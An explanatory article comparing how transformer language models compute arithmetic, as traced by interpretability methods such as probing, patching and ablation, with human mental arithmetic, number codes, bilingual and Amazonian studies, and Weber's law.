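# Arithmetic in language models compared with human mental arithmetic and number sense

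## What is being compared, and how it is measured

Numerical cognition is the part of cognitive science that studies how people and other animals estimate, count and calculate. For more than a century, psychologists have timed people doing mental arithmetic, collected their mistakes and examined patients who lost the ability after brain damage. Neuroscientists later added brain scans and recordings from single cells. The same questions now arise about large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models learned to continue "36+59=" with "95" through training to predict the next piece of a text, without being programmed to add. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, have examined several of these models to find out how they produce correct sums.

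### One sum on its way through a transformer

Nearly all of these models are transformers, networks that pass a text through a stack of layers and predict its next token. A token is the unit of text that a model receives as input and produces as output. Models differ in how they split numbers into tokens. Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, has a single token for every number of up to three digits, so "36+59=" becomes four tokens: 36, +, 59 and =. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), OpenAI's recent open models use the same scheme, while the Qwen models and the early Llama models give each digit its own token. A Qwen model therefore receives the same problem as six tokens: 3, 6, +, 5, 9 and =.

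The model starts by looking up a long list of numbers for each token. This list, which stays with its token all the way up the stack, is the residual stream. Every layer reads it and adds to it in two steps, attention and MLP:

new state = old state + attention output + MLP output

Each layer adds to the state without overwriting it, so the state after the last layer is the starting list plus everything the layers added. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this additive structure central to the field because it lets researchers split a computation into contributions from individual parts.

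The attention step moves information between tokens. At the outset, the state at "=" contains nothing about 36 or 59. Each attention head computes how much weight to give every earlier position and copies a weighted mix of information from those positions. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) step, the feed-forward part of the layer, then works on each position separately. Each of its thousands of neurons computes a single activation from the state at that position, multiplies its own fixed list of numbers by that activation, and adds the result to the state. After the last layer, the model compares the state at "=" with a stored list for every token in its vocabulary, which gives each possible next token a score called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. If 95 has the highest logit, it is the model's most likely answer.

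In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) traced prompts such as "226-68=" through Llama 3 8B. Very few attention heads mattered, and each copied information from one operand or the operator to the final position. The MLPs in the upper half of the model then produced the answer there. For example, one neuron in layer 24 was active on subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raised the logits of the numbers in that range. On "226-68=", it was one of many neurons that each slightly raised the logit of 158.

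GPT-NeoX-20B, an older open model, divides the work between attention and MLP steps in a similar way. In *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) applied the final scoring step after every attention and MLP step to find out which token the model would have produced at that point. The first operand ranked first after some attention step in 49% of the sums and the second operand in 45%, while neither ranked first after any MLP step. For larger sums, the right answer rose towards the top only around layers 35 to 40 of 44. In 64% of cases, only one of the two operands ever ranked first. The model needs both, so the other must be in the stream in a form that the final scoring step does not pick up.

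### One pass or several

A transformer puts out one token per pass through its layers. Llama 3 8B must therefore have all of 95 ready when the state at "=" reaches the top. A model with digit tokens needs only the 9 at that point and can leave the 5 to the next pass, when the 9 has joined the input. (It cannot ignore the units altogether: 3 and 5 make 8, and only the carry from 6+9 turns it into 9.)

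To test how much the tokenization of numbers matters, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, trained small four-layer transformers from scratch on three-digit sums. They separately varied whether the input and output numbers were written as single tokens or as digits. Models that wrote digits learned quickly and reliably whatever the form of the input, while models that wrote the whole result as one token did not. The best models reached 100% accuracy with digits in both input and output, 98.9% with digits in and whole numbers out, and 85.3% with whole numbers in both, so the input format seems to matter too. They also checked 120 recent papers on numerical reasoning. Only 11 mentioned how the tested models tokenized numbers, and 83 compared models that tokenized them differently without noting the difference.

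Large commercial models can get sums wrong because of how they split numbers into tokens. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 split long numbers into chunks of three digits from the left, so 8302080 becomes 830, 208 and 0, and the chunks of the operands may not line up with those of the answer. In *Tokenization counts*, Singh and Strouse (2024) inserted commas to force a split from the right. On additions with seven to nine digits, accuracy rose from 75.6% to 97.8% for GPT-3.5 and from 84.4% to 98.9% for GPT-4. Other separators worked about as well, but separators that kept the split from the left did not help, which rules out the extra tokens as the cause of the improvement. GPT-3.5 also did nearly as well when it received the plain numbers and repeated the problem with commas before answering.

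That repetition is a small example of written-out reasoning. Every token a model writes becomes input to its next pass, so the model can keep an intermediate result in the text instead of having to fit it into a single pass through its layers. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports an experiment that copied single internal states from runs with written reasoning into runs where the model had to answer at once. On average, 17% of the copied states were enough to recover the right answer in Llama 3.1 8B and 28% in Qwen 2.5 7B, so some states evidently held information that the direct run lacked.

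Neither way of answering matches mental arithmetic neatly. A person adding 36 and 59 in their head writes nothing down but may take several steps in sequence, as many as the sum requires, while a model answering in one pass has a fixed number of layers. Most methods for tracing a model's computation explain a single output token, as Barez and colleagues point out, so most of what researchers know about model arithmetic concerns one-pass answers.

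### Looking inside a model

A probe is a simple classifier or regression that a researcher trains to predict some quantity from a model's internal activity. A linear probe computes Wh + b, where h is the state at one layer and position, and the researcher fits W and b on labelled examples. Nikankin and colleagues trained probes to pick the right answer out of 1,000 candidates in Llama 3 8B. The probes succeeded only at the final position, and only from layer 16 onwards. In the small models that Baeumel and colleagues trained, probes at the "=" sign could recover all three digits of the result if the model had to write them as one token. If it wrote separate digits, they could recover only the digit due next. (The digits ran in reverse order, units first, which spares the model from looking ahead for a carry.)

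A probe can decode a quantity that the model does not use. For example, a probe might well detect from the state at 36 that 36 is a perfect square, which is irrelevant to the addition. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) demonstrated this with an older type of network. The researchers added a property to the training data as random noise, so it did not help with the task, and a probe still recovered it well above chance. A flexible probe can also do the computation itself. One safeguard is a control task, in which the researcher trains the same probe on random labels and subtracts its accuracy on those labels from its accuracy on the real property.

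Another test is to remove the decoded information and see whether performance changes. If w is the direction the probe uses, the researcher replaces h with h − (h·w/‖w‖²)w, which has no component along w. A drop in performance suggests that the model used the information, provided the removal did not damage something else. If performance does not drop, the model may still use the information, because it may hold a second copy elsewhere.

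Activation patching tests more directly whether a model uses the information it represents. For example, a researcher runs "36+59=" and "36+21=", stores one attention head's activity from the second run, and then reruns "36+59=" with that activity in place of the head's own. If probability shifts from 95 towards 57, the head carries the second operand. Nikankin and colleagues did this for each MLP layer and attention head at each position, with pairs such as "226-68=" and "21+17=". Their score is the average of the relative rise in the probability of the other problem's answer and the relative fall in the probability of the right one.

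Ablation switches parts off, either by setting their activity to zero or by fixing it at its average over many prompts. Researchers use it to check a circuit, the subset of a model's parts that does most of the work on one task. They ablate everything outside the proposed circuit and measure how much of the behaviour survives. For Llama 3 8B Nikankin and colleagues compared the logit of the right answer under three conditions and computed

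faithfulness = (circuit alone − everything ablated) / (whole model − everything ablated)

The arithmetic circuit scored 0.96 on average over the four basic operations, and about 200 neurons in each middle and late layer, or about 1.5% of the total, were enough for a high score. This is a strong result for the field, where circuits typically explain 60–80% of a behaviour. However, the model had answered all the prompts correctly, so the circuit accounts only for its right answers, which limits any comparison with people. Other circuits, including the one that Anthropic's researchers traced for 36+59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku, come from different models and methods.

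### Measuring people

Psychologists infer the steps of a calculation largely from behavior, because they can't store the activity of one part of a person's brain and replay it during another sum. Their oldest tool is response time. If people take longer over 36+59 than over 36+52, the carry in 36+59 probably takes extra work. Mistakes also give clues to the steps. For 36+59, an answer of 85 suggests a lost carry, while 94 looks more like a slip in adding the units.

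Brain damage is closer to ablation. Some patients can still subtract but no longer multiply, and others show the reverse, which suggests that the two operations rely on partly separate tissue. But damage from a stroke follows blood vessels, so researchers can't choose its borders. Neuroscientists also record from single neurons with electrodes, mostly in monkeys, and scan human brains during calculation. Like probes, both methods can pick up activity that accompanies a calculation without helping to produce it.

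Researchers can also ask people how they solved a problem. Someone given 59 + 36 may say they added 60 to 36 and took 1 away, a strategy that would be hard to detect from response times alone. These reports cover only what people notice and remember, and being asked may change how they solve the next problem.

Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, pair these methods with tools for studying models. They match people's error patterns with systematic errors in models, and brain recordings and scans with activation patching and the analysis of artificial neurons. Response time has no direct equivalent because a model uses the same number of layers for every token, so researchers have to find substitutes. As a result, researchers have a lot of behavioural data on people but few direct interventions, while for the best-studied circuits in models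 they have detailed interventions but often little behavioural data beyond accuracy.

### Four kinds of resemblance

Ku and colleagues take their framework from the neuroscientist David Marr, who described information-processing systems at three levels: the problem a system solves, the representations and steps it uses, and the physical parts that carry them out. A brain and a transformer can be given the same problem, but their physical parts differ. Most of the dispute about whether they add alike concerns the second level, their representations and steps, where "alike" can mean several things.

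Two systems may give the *same answers*. They may have the *same pattern of errors and difficulty*, so that the same problems take them longer or lead to mistakes, and their wrong answers are similar. They may use the *same kind of representation*, for example by both holding 36 as two decimal digits, or both as a rough position on a scale. Or they may follow the *same procedure*, taking the same steps in the same order.

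Any of these similarities can hold without the others, as four ways of getting 95 from 36 and 59 show. A schoolchild writes the numbers in columns, adds 6 and 9, puts down 5 and carries 1. An old mechanical adding machine does the same with ten-position wheels, where a full turn of the units wheel moves the tens wheel on by one. A computer chip also adds column by column with carries, but in binary. A shopper thinks "36 and 60 is 96, less 1". The child and the adding machine share both decimal digits and a procedure, but only the child sometimes forgets the carry and writes 85. The child and the chip share a procedure but not a representation. The child and the shopper may both think in decimal digits, but they use different procedures. Two people can also make the same mistake using different procedures, since someone who adds the tens to get 80 and the units to get 15, then drops the ten,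 also ends up with 85.

Interpretability researchers make a similar distinction when they compare neural networks with one another. Barez and colleagues separate the claim that independently trained models learn the same algorithms from the stronger claim that they learn the same internal representations. They find better support for shared algorithms, because measures of similarity between representations have proved fragile.

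GPT-3.5 can match a person's accuracy at addition while making different kinds of errors. When the numbers in Singh and Strouse's additions were written with commas, it missed only 25 of 1,300 problems, which is about as accurate as a careful person with a pencil. Its accuracy did not fall as the number of carries grew, although carries make sums harder for people. This is weak evidence of a difference, because so few errors left little room for a trend. Its mistakes on numbers without commas are stronger evidence. When the answer was longer than both operands, it got about 8% of the sums right, and in nearly all the others the first three digits were correct and the fourth was wrong. The second token of the answer begins at the fourth digit, which has no special role in how people add.

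## Three codes for number, and which of them depend on language

To tell whether people and language models represent 59 in the same way, we first need to know how people represent it. A person can see 59 as two digits, hear it as "fifty-nine" or "cinquante-neuf", and know without calculating that it is a little less than 60. According to one theory, these are three separate codes in the brain, and each kind of arithmetic uses the code that suits it. According to the main rival theory, people use digits and words only for input and output, and do all calculation in a single code that is independent of notation and language. The two theories make different predictions about what happens when people learn a sum in one language and then do it in another.

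### The triple-code model

The French neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene proposed the triple-code model in 1992. In 1995, he and the neurologist Laurent Cohen assigned each code to a location in the brain. Dehaene (2002), in *Verbal and Nonverbal Representations of Numbers in the Human Brain*, describes the codes roughly as follows.

| Code | How it holds 59 | Proposed location | Typical uses |
|---|---|---|---|
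| Digit code | The string of digits 5, 9 | Underside of the brain towards the back, in both hemispheres | Calculating with several digits, telling odd from even |
| Word code | The word sequence "fifty-nine" | Language areas of the left hemisphere | Facts learned by rote, such as "nine times nine, eighty-one" |
| Magnitude code | A position on a mental number line, which overlaps with the positions of nearby numbers | Lower part of the parietal lobes, in both hemispheres | Comparing numbers, judging how close they are, subtracting |

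In the left hemisphere, pathways connect all three codes in both directions. One pathway runs directly from digits to words, so a person can read 59 aloud without thinking about how much it is. The right hemisphere has only the digit and magnitude codes and the pathways between them. Frontal areas keep track of the calculation's goal and select the pathways.

People can solve a simple problem such as 4 + 2 by two routes. On the direct route, the person turns the digits into the words "four plus two", which trigger the memorized answer "six". Dehaene assigns this recall to a loop in the left hemisphere that connects the cortex with deeper structures, the basal ganglia and the thalamus. On the indirect route, the person turns 4 and 2 into magnitudes, the parietal areas combine them, and the language areas name the result. People take the indirect route when they have no rote answer, which is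 usually the case for subtraction because few children recite subtraction tables as they do multiplication tables.

On this model, 7 x 8 takes the direct route. Someone who sees the problem in print recognizes the digits, converts them to "seven times eight" and recalls "fifty-six" without using the sizes of the three numbers. Solving 59 - 36 requires several codes. Hardly anyone knows "fifty-nine minus thirty-six" by heart, so a person may use the digit code to line up the digits and work column by column. The subtractions in the columns, 9 - 6 and 5 - 3, use the magnitude code. The person then converts the answer to the words "twenty-three".

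"Is 52 nearer 50 or 60?" needs only the magnitude code once the person has read the digits. On the number line 52 lies close to 50, and the person can point to 50 without putting any of the numbers into words. (They could also work out that 52 is 2 away from 50 and 8 away from 60, but that would be two subtractions. The model assigns codes to methods, and people can choose their method.)

Brain scans support part of this scheme. In an experiment that Dehaene describes, people in a scanner saw single digits and had to compare them with 5, multiply them by 3, subtract them from 11 or name them. The intraparietal sulcus, a groove in the parietal lobe, was active in all three calculation tasks, mainly on the right for comparison, mainly on the left for multiplication and on both sides for subtraction. Naming a digit produced little or no activity there. This fits the idea that people use a magnitude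 code when they calculate but not when they read digits aloud. The activity during multiplication is harder to explain, because recalling a product by rote should not require magnitudes. Perhaps recalling the product in words also brought its size to mind.

Scalp electrodes track the timing of brain activity more closely than a scanner does, and their recordings indicate when the notation of a number stops mattering. When people compared two numbers, early visual activity appeared on both sides of the brain for digits but only on the left for number words. Later activity over the parietal lobes varied with the distance between the two numbers and was the same for digits and words. Dehaene takes this as evidence that the magnitude code is independent of notation. Roi Cohen Kadosh and Vincent Walsh disputed that in 2009, arguing that different groups of parietal neurons handle different notations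 unless a task requires a more abstract code.

Dehaene, Cohen and two colleagues revised the anatomy in 2003. They narrowed the magnitude code to one stretch of the intraparietal sulcus and assigned rote facts to the left angular gyrus, a parietal region that borders the language areas. They kept the distinction between facts stored as words and quantities represented on a mental number line.

### One abstract code instead

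The neuropsychologist Michael McCloskey put all calculation into one code. In his model, separate mechanisms recognize digits and number words, and each converts what it recognizes into the same abstract form, which specifies how many of each power of ten the number contains. Both 59 and "fifty-nine" become

{5}10EXP1, {9}10EXP0

or five tens and nine ones. A store of arithmetic facts and a set of calculation procedures work only on this form, and further mechanisms turn the result back into digits or words. For 7 x 8, the store supplies {5}10EXP1, {6}10EXP0, and the same entry serves someone who reads the problem in digits, hears it in English or hears it in French. The procedures for 59 - 36 work on tens and ones in the same form, and so does the comparison of 52 with 50 and 60.

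Both theories therefore contain a code that is independent of notation, and the scalp recordings during comparison fit either of them. The theories differ on whether 7 x 8 has to pass through such a code. If McCloskey is right, notation and language can affect only the conversion into and out of that code. If Dehaene is right, people store the fact as a string of words in a particular language, so a person who knows it in Russian does not automatically know it in English. Dehaene also relies on evidence from brain damage, including two patients who could no longer read numerals aloud reliably or calculate with them but still picked the larger of two without error. This is hard to explain if comparison and calculation start from the same code.

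Experimenters have found that bilinguals solve arithmetic problems faster and more accurately in their first language. Some people who learned arithmetic in one language and then moved abroad still add up a bill in that language, even if they now speak and dream in another. Spelke and Tsivkin (2001), in *Language and number*, pointed out that both theories can explain this. If arithmetic facts consist of words, as Dehaene holds, a person has to translate the problem into the language in which they learned the fact, or work out the answer afresh. If the facts are abstract, the person has had more practice at converting first-language number words into the abstract form and back. To separate these explanations, a researcher has to teach people new facts in both of their languages and give them equal practice with the number words in each.

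### Teaching bilinguals new sums

In 1999 Dehaene, Spelke and colleagues reported training experiments in *Sources of Mathematical Thinking*. According to MIT News at the time, people fluent in Russian and English learned additions in one of the languages, some with exact answers and some with estimates, and then took tests in both. What they learned about exact sums transferred poorly to the other language and to new sums, while what they learned about estimating carried over between languages. In brain scans, exact arithmetic drew on networks also involved in associating words, while approximate arithmetic drew on parietal areas on both sides of the brain involved in visual and spatial processing.

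Spelke and Tsivkin designed a longer experiment to deal with the objection about practice. Their eight participants were students in Ithaca, New York, all native Russian speakers who had started learning English at about 15 and had lived in the United States for three to five years. Each student learned six sets of twelve problems, three in each language. Each problem appeared on a screen, written entirely in words, with two possible answers.

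Four of the sets required exact answers. In two of these, the students added 54 or 63 to two-digit numbers. For fifty-four plus forty-eight, they chose between "one hundred two" and "ninety-two", so the units digit alone could not give them the answer. In the other two, they added in base 6 or base 8. In base 6, two plus five is "one-one", meaning one six and one unit. The remaining two sets required estimates of cube roots and base-2 logarithms. A student might have to decide whether the cube root of twenty-nine was closer to three or four.

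Half of the problems in each set used numbers that also appeared in different problems in the other language. Students therefore practised reading those number words in both Russian and English but learned each sum in only one of them. After two training sessions in each language, the students took a test on all six sets in both languages.

All eight students solved the exact problems faster in the language in which they had learned them, whether that was Russian or English. They all preferred to do everyday arithmetic in Russian, but they were faster in English on sums they had learned in English. On the cube roots and logarithms, they were equally fast in both languages. Errors were rare, so the differences in speed did not come from carelessness.

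Practice with the number words made no difference. When the students took the test in the language they had not trained in, they needed 2.84 seconds on average for problems whose numbers they had practised in both languages, and 2.74 seconds for problems whose numbers they had practised only in the training language. On McCloskey's account, practising the numbers in both languages should have made the conversion quicker and so shortened the response time. Spelke and Tsivkin concluded that people store exact facts at least partly in a particular language, as Dehaene had proposed.

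The students estimated new cube roots as fast as the ones they had practised, but they were slower on new exact sums, even when these resembled the old ones. Spelke and Tsivkin attribute this difference to the form of the two codes. On the number line, a large number occupies a blurred region, so practice with one number also helps with its neighbours. An exact sum may be little more than a string of words, so knowing one doesn't help with another.

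However, some of what the students learned about exact sums carried over between languages. In the language they had not trained in, they were faster on exact sums they had learned in the other language than on new ones. Spelke and Tsivkin offer two explanations without choosing between them. Part of an exact fact may be independent of language, or the students may have translated the problem into the training language, recalled the answer and translated it back.

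Cube roots also differ from sums in ways unrelated to exactness. They have one operand instead of two, and the answers in this experiment were small, familiar numbers. In a second experiment, Spelke and Tsivkin therefore gave everybody additions, and one group learned exact answers while another learned approximate ones. In a third, students read invented history and geography lessons that contained both exact numbers and facts without numbers. Participants again retrieved exact numbers faster in the language in which they had learned them, but retrieved approximate answers and facts without numbers equally well in either language. People often remember things better in the setting in which they learned them, and a change of language is a change of setting. If that fully explained the results, the change of language should also have impaired recall of the facts without numbers.

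These experiments are good evidence against a single abstract store for arithmetic facts, although the first and most detailed one tested only eight students. They are weaker evidence about the concept of number itself. The students were as fast on new estimates as on old ones, so they had probably not memorized individual estimates, and a change of language had little to disrupt. They did memorize the exact sums, in words. But someone can store "fifty-four plus forty-eight, one hundred two" as a phrase and still have a concept of exactly 102 that doesn't depend on it. To find out whether people need number words for that concept, researchers have to study people who lack the words.

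### People without words for larger numbers

Estimation does not need words. Xu and Spelke (2000), in *Large number discrimination in 6-month-old infants*, found that babies could tell 8 objects from 16, but not 8 from 12, after controlling for other differences between the displays. Exact number is harder to test in babies, so the best evidence comes from adults in the Amazon whose languages have few or no words for exact quantities.

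The Mundurukú language, spoken in Brazil, has number words only up to about five. Its expression for five means something like "a handful" and also covers somewhat larger quantities. Pierre Pica, Dehaene and two colleagues tested 55 Mundurukú speakers and ten French speakers in 2004. In one task, the participants watched two large groups of dots disappear into a can and judged whether together they outnumbered a third group. The Mundurukú speakers did about as well as the French speakers. In another task, some dots went into the can, some came out, and the participants had to work out how many were left. The answer was always none, one or two, so everyone had a way to express it. The French speakers were almost always right, while the accuracy of the Mundurukú speakers fell as the starting number rose.

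This result supports Dehaene's separation of exact from approximate arithmetic but exposes a gap in the triple-code model. The model assigns subtraction to the magnitude code, which the Mundurukú speakers evidently had. That code represents seven and five only approximately, so it can give only an approximate difference. If people get exactly 2, something else must make the quantities exact, presumably the digits or the words. Even a subtraction that nobody has learned by rote, such as 59 - 36, would then depend on symbols for its exactness, whatever part the magnitude code plays.

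The Pirahã, a small group who also live in the Brazilian Amazon, have even fewer number words. In a 2004 study, Peter Gordon understood their language to have words for "one", "two" and "many". He asked a few adults to lay out objects to match a row he had set up, and to say whether any nuts were left in a can after he had taken some out one by one. They were accurate up to two or three. Beyond that, their answers were right on average, but the spread of the answers grew in proportion to the number, as is typical of the approximate number system. Gordon took this as a case in which a language's lack of words limits what its speakers can think.

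Michael Frank and colleagues repeated the tests and published a different conclusion in 2008. When they showed Pirahã speakers a set that shrank one by one from ten objects, the speakers used the supposed word for "one" for as many as six, so it seems to mean "few". On this evidence, Pirahã has no word for any exact number. The researchers then gave 14 adults the matching tasks. The participants matched quantities up to ten almost perfectly when they could place one balloon against each spool of thread, but made errors when the spools were hidden or dropped into a can one at a time. Frank and colleagues concluded that the Pirahã understand what an exact match is, and that number words are a tool for keeping track of a quantity when it's out of sight or when time has passed.

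The disagreement is about the simplest of these tasks, in which the objects stay in view. Gordon's participants made errors on it, while Frank's made hardly any. In 2012 Caleb Everett and Keren Madora tested Pirahã speakers again and found errors above three even with everything in view. They suggested that Frank's participants had already been taught something about numbers. If so, the 2008 result is weaker evidence about people without number words. Success in this task is also hard to interpret, because someone can match the sets perfectly by putting one balloon beside each spool, without representing any total. The task may therefore show only an understanding of one-to-one pairing.

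Some evidence from people who have number words supports the view that the words are a tool. English-speaking adults, who have known how to count since childhood, do similar tasks less exactly when a second verbal task occupies their inner speech. They seem to use the words in the moment to store and work on a quantity, and to estimate when the words aren't available. That would explain why Pirahã speakers fail the memory tasks, but it leaves open whether anyone would arrive at the idea of exactly seven without learning to count. The Pirahã also have little use for exact counts in daily life, so tests of a handful of adults in a few villages can't separate the effects of language from those of habit.

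### Digits, words and magnitudes in a language model

A language model receives "59" and "fifty-nine" as different tokens, so the two forms start out as separate lists of numbers. It is less clear whether the higher layers represent them in a similar way, or whether the model has anything like a separate magnitude code.

Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *The Representational Geometry of Number*, studied how four models represent the numbers one to nine, written as digits and as English words. Two were older models: BERT, which Google trained to fill in missing words, and GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The others were Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math, a version with extra training on mathematical texts. The researchers put each number into short sentences that used it in different ways, such as giving a quantity ("I have a total of 3 apples"), comparing, adding, or stating which number comes next. They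 then recorded the model's internal state at the number's token, about three quarters of the way through the layers.

On a two-dimensional map of these states, digits and words occupied separate regions, and within each group of sentences the numbers appeared in order from one to nine. Hu and colleagues conclude that the models keep the two notations apart but arrange the numbers in the same way in both. That would be a middle position between Dehaene and McCloskey, with separate codes that share a structure. But this map is the only evidence for digits and words. It was made with t-SNE, which keeps similar items close together but distorts the distances between groups, so the size of the gap between digits and words means little.

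The researchers compared the different uses of a number more precisely, using digit forms. After they rotated and rescaled the pattern for one use to fit the pattern for another, the remaining mismatch averaged about 0.010, compared with 0.077 to 0.273 when they shuffled the numbers. In Qwen2.5-Math, the directions along which the numbers varied in one use generally accounted for less than 20% of the variation in another. The model thus appears to keep the same arrangement of numbers for different uses, but along largely different directions. However, two patterns of only nine numbers are much easier to fit to each other than two patterns of a thousand.

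Hu and colleagues also looked for size and parity in Qwen2.5-Math. They fitted one direction to the size of the numbers and another to the difference between odd and even. The two directions were nearly at right angles (88.8 degrees), and odd and even numbers separated in the same way for digits and for words. The direction for prime versus composite numbers was 68.8 degrees from the size direction, which makes sense because composite numbers become more common as numbers grow. In the triple-code model, parity belongs to the digit code and size to the magnitude code, in different parts of the brain. In Qwen2.5-Math, both are separate directions in the state of a single token. Since these are probe directions, the model may not use them when it calculates.

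### The same neurons for symbols, word problems and code

Nikankin and colleagues had traced the arithmetic neurons of Llama 3 8B on bare expressions. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) intervened directly in Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.2 1B. They gave the models each problem as an expression, as Python code and as a word problem.

The models' accuracy depended heavily on the form of the problem. Llama 3 8B solved 75.4% of multiplication problems written as expressions, 96.9% written as code and 65.3% written as word problems. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, solved only 21.0% written as expressions but 73.3% written as code. It would be strange for a person to know 7 x 8 in a line of code but not on a worksheet. One possible explanation is that the models have separate arithmetic circuits for each form.

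Naganna and colleagues trained probes to read the answer from the state at the last token. In Llama 3 8B, the probes reached 50% accuracy at layer 19 of 32 for all three forms. They then used activation patching to rank the neurons from layer 16 upwards, separately for each form and each operation. The rankings overlapped most among the top 50 to 100 neurons in each layer, and progressively less further down.

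Ablating all the MLP neurons in these layers except about 100 to 500 shared ones per layer left performance on addition and subtraction nearly normal. Multiplication and division needed more neurons. Ablating only the shared neurons made performance fall quickly, while ablating the same number of random neurons had little effect.

The most informative experiment used problems that the model solved in one form and failed in another. For instance, when the model got a sum right as code and wrong as an expression, the researchers copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80% to 85% in multiplication. Copying random neurons corrected almost none. For division, copying from word problems corrected about 90%, but copying from code gave less consistent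 results, which worsened with more neurons.

Naganna and colleagues conclude that the model has one arithmetic circuit for all three forms, and that it fails when something sets this circuit to the wrong state. The copying experiment supports the first claim well, since the later layers evidently use the shared neurons in the same way whatever the form of the problem. It is weaker evidence about the cause of the failures. The shared neurons push the model towards particular answers, so copying their activity from a successful run supplies most of the right answer. Their wrong activity in failed runs depends on the earlier layers and the attention heads, and the researchers did not study either in the three forms.

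Individual neurons kept their roles less consistently than the circuit as a whole did. For addition in Llama 3 8B, 594 of the 784 shared neurons matched at least one known type of rule, such as responding to results in a certain range or with a certain last digit. About 54% of the neurons had exactly the same set of types in all three forms, compared with 5% when the researchers shuffled the labels. For subtraction, multiplication and division, only 20% to 25% matched exactly, which is still far above chance. This measure is strict, because a neuron can belong to several types and all of them have to agree, but some neurons did change roles. For example, 167 of the shared addition neurons responded to the range of an operand in expressions, and only 96 did so in code.

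This arrangement resembles McCloskey's theory more than Dehaene's, because the form of the problem affects the early stages and a common mechanism then produces the answer. But the experiment does not test the point on which the two theories differ. The researchers chose these models for their single-token numbers, which implies that the numbers stayed numerals even in the word problems. A story about 59 apples gives Llama 3 the same token for 59 as the expression "59-36=" does, so the model never has to convert the word "fifty-nine" into another form. Naganna and colleagues also identified the neurons separately for each operation, so they can't tell whether multiplication and subtraction use different parts of the model, as Dehaene proposes they do in the brain.

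A closer parallel to the bilingual experiments would give a model "59 - 36", "fifty-nine minus thirty-six" and "cinquante-neuf moins trente-six", and ask for exact answers in some cases and estimates in others. If the model works as McCloskey proposed people do, the same middle-layer neurons should produce the answer in every case. If it works as Dehaene proposed, switching off neurons that matter for 7 x 8 in English should impair French answers less, while neurons that matter for estimates should matter equally in both languages. Researchers could also teach a model new sums in one language and test it in another, as the bilingual experiments did with people. Neither Hu and colleagues nor Naganna and colleagues varied the language or asked for estimates.

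Even if a model's results on such a test looked just like those of the Russian students, they would need a different explanation. Spelke and Tsivkin explain the students' estimates by a sense of magnitude that people share with other animals and have as babies, before they know any words. Children later attach number words to it. A model trained only on text starts without this sense, and it can learn how big 59 is only from the texts in which "59" and "fifty-nine" occur. If its estimates carried over from English to French better than its exact answers did, the cause would have to lie in the text or the training. For example, small differences between what the model learned in the two languages could make an exact answer wrong but still leave an estimate close enough.

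## Approximate magnitude in people and in language models

A person can often tell which of two crowds is larger without counting. People and many other animals do this with the approximate number system, which represents quantities with an error that grows with the quantity. Dehaene's magnitude code extends the same system to digits and number words. It appears in behaviour mainly as a regular pattern of errors and delays, which researchers have also looked for in language models.

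### Telling 100 dots from 115

Suppose someone sees two clouds of dots for a moment, one with 100 dots and one with 115, and has to pick the larger. This is hard, although a difference of 15 is obvious between 10 dots and 25. According to Weber's law, named after the nineteenth-century physiologist Ernst Heinrich Weber, the smallest difference a person can detect is a constant fraction of the quantity:

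ΔS / S = k

The constant k is the Weber fraction. Psychologists often count a difference as detected if the person picks the larger quantity 75% of the time. By that standard, someone with a Weber fraction of 0.15 needs 3 extra dots at 20, 15 at 100 and 150 at 1,000. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) gives 0.10 to 0.25 as the usual human range. Someone at 0.10 would pick the larger of 100 and 115 dots about 84% of the time, and someone at 0.25 about 65%. Xu and Spelke's six-month-olds, who failed to tell 8 from 12, evidently needed a much larger difference.

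### Distance, size and ratio

In 1967 Robert Moyer and Thomas Landauer asked Stanford students to pick the larger of two digits as fast as they could. The students were slower and made slightly more errors when the digits were close together (Shultz, Nobandegani and Wang, 2022, *A Neural Model of Number Comparison with Surprisingly Robust Generalization*). Digits are exact symbols, so there is no obvious reason why comparing 8 with 9 should be harder than comparing 2 with 9. Moyer and Landauer knew of the same pattern in comparisons of length, weight and loudness, and suggested that people turn digits into magnitudes before comparing them.

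Later experiments added two related effects:

- The distance effect is Moyer and Landauer's result: 1 against 9 is faster than 1 against 2.
- The size effect appears when the distance stays the same: 1 against 2 is faster than 8 against 9.
- The ratio effect combines them: comparisons get faster as the larger number becomes a greater multiple of the smaller.

Distance and ratio are hard to separate for single digits. Shultz and colleagues calculated that the difference between two digits and the ratio of the smaller to the larger correlate at −0.84 across the 36 pairs of different digits from 1 to 9.

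### Two scales with almost the same errors

Psychologists have two main explanations of Weber's law. In the first, which Dehaene favours, the mental number line is logarithmic, so 10, 100 and 1,000 are equally spaced, and every position is equally blurred. In the second, which Charles Gallistel and Rochel Gelman proposed, numbers are evenly spaced, but the blur grows in proportion to the number.

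Let w be the amount of blur. On the logarithmic line, the estimate of n varies around ln n with a standard deviation of w. On the linear line, it varies around n with a standard deviation of w × n. If the blur follows a bell curve, the chance of correctly choosing b over a smaller number a is

logarithmic line: Φ( ln(b/a) / (√2 · w) )

linear line: Φ( (b − a) / (w · √(a² + b²)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Both depend only on the ratio b/a, so both produce Weber's law. With w = 0.15 they predict:

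| Comparison | Logarithmic line | Linear line |
|---|---|---|
| 100 and 105 | 59.1% | 59.1% |
| 100 and 115 | 74.5% | 74.4% |
| 100 and 130 | 89.2% | 88.9% |
| 100 and 150 | 97.2% | 96.8% |

A linear scale on which the estimate of a number n has a blur of w × n and a logarithmic scale with a constant blur of w predict nearly the same comparison data, because taking the logarithm of the linear estimate gives a blur of about w. An experimenter would need tens of thousands of trials to tell the two accounts apart.

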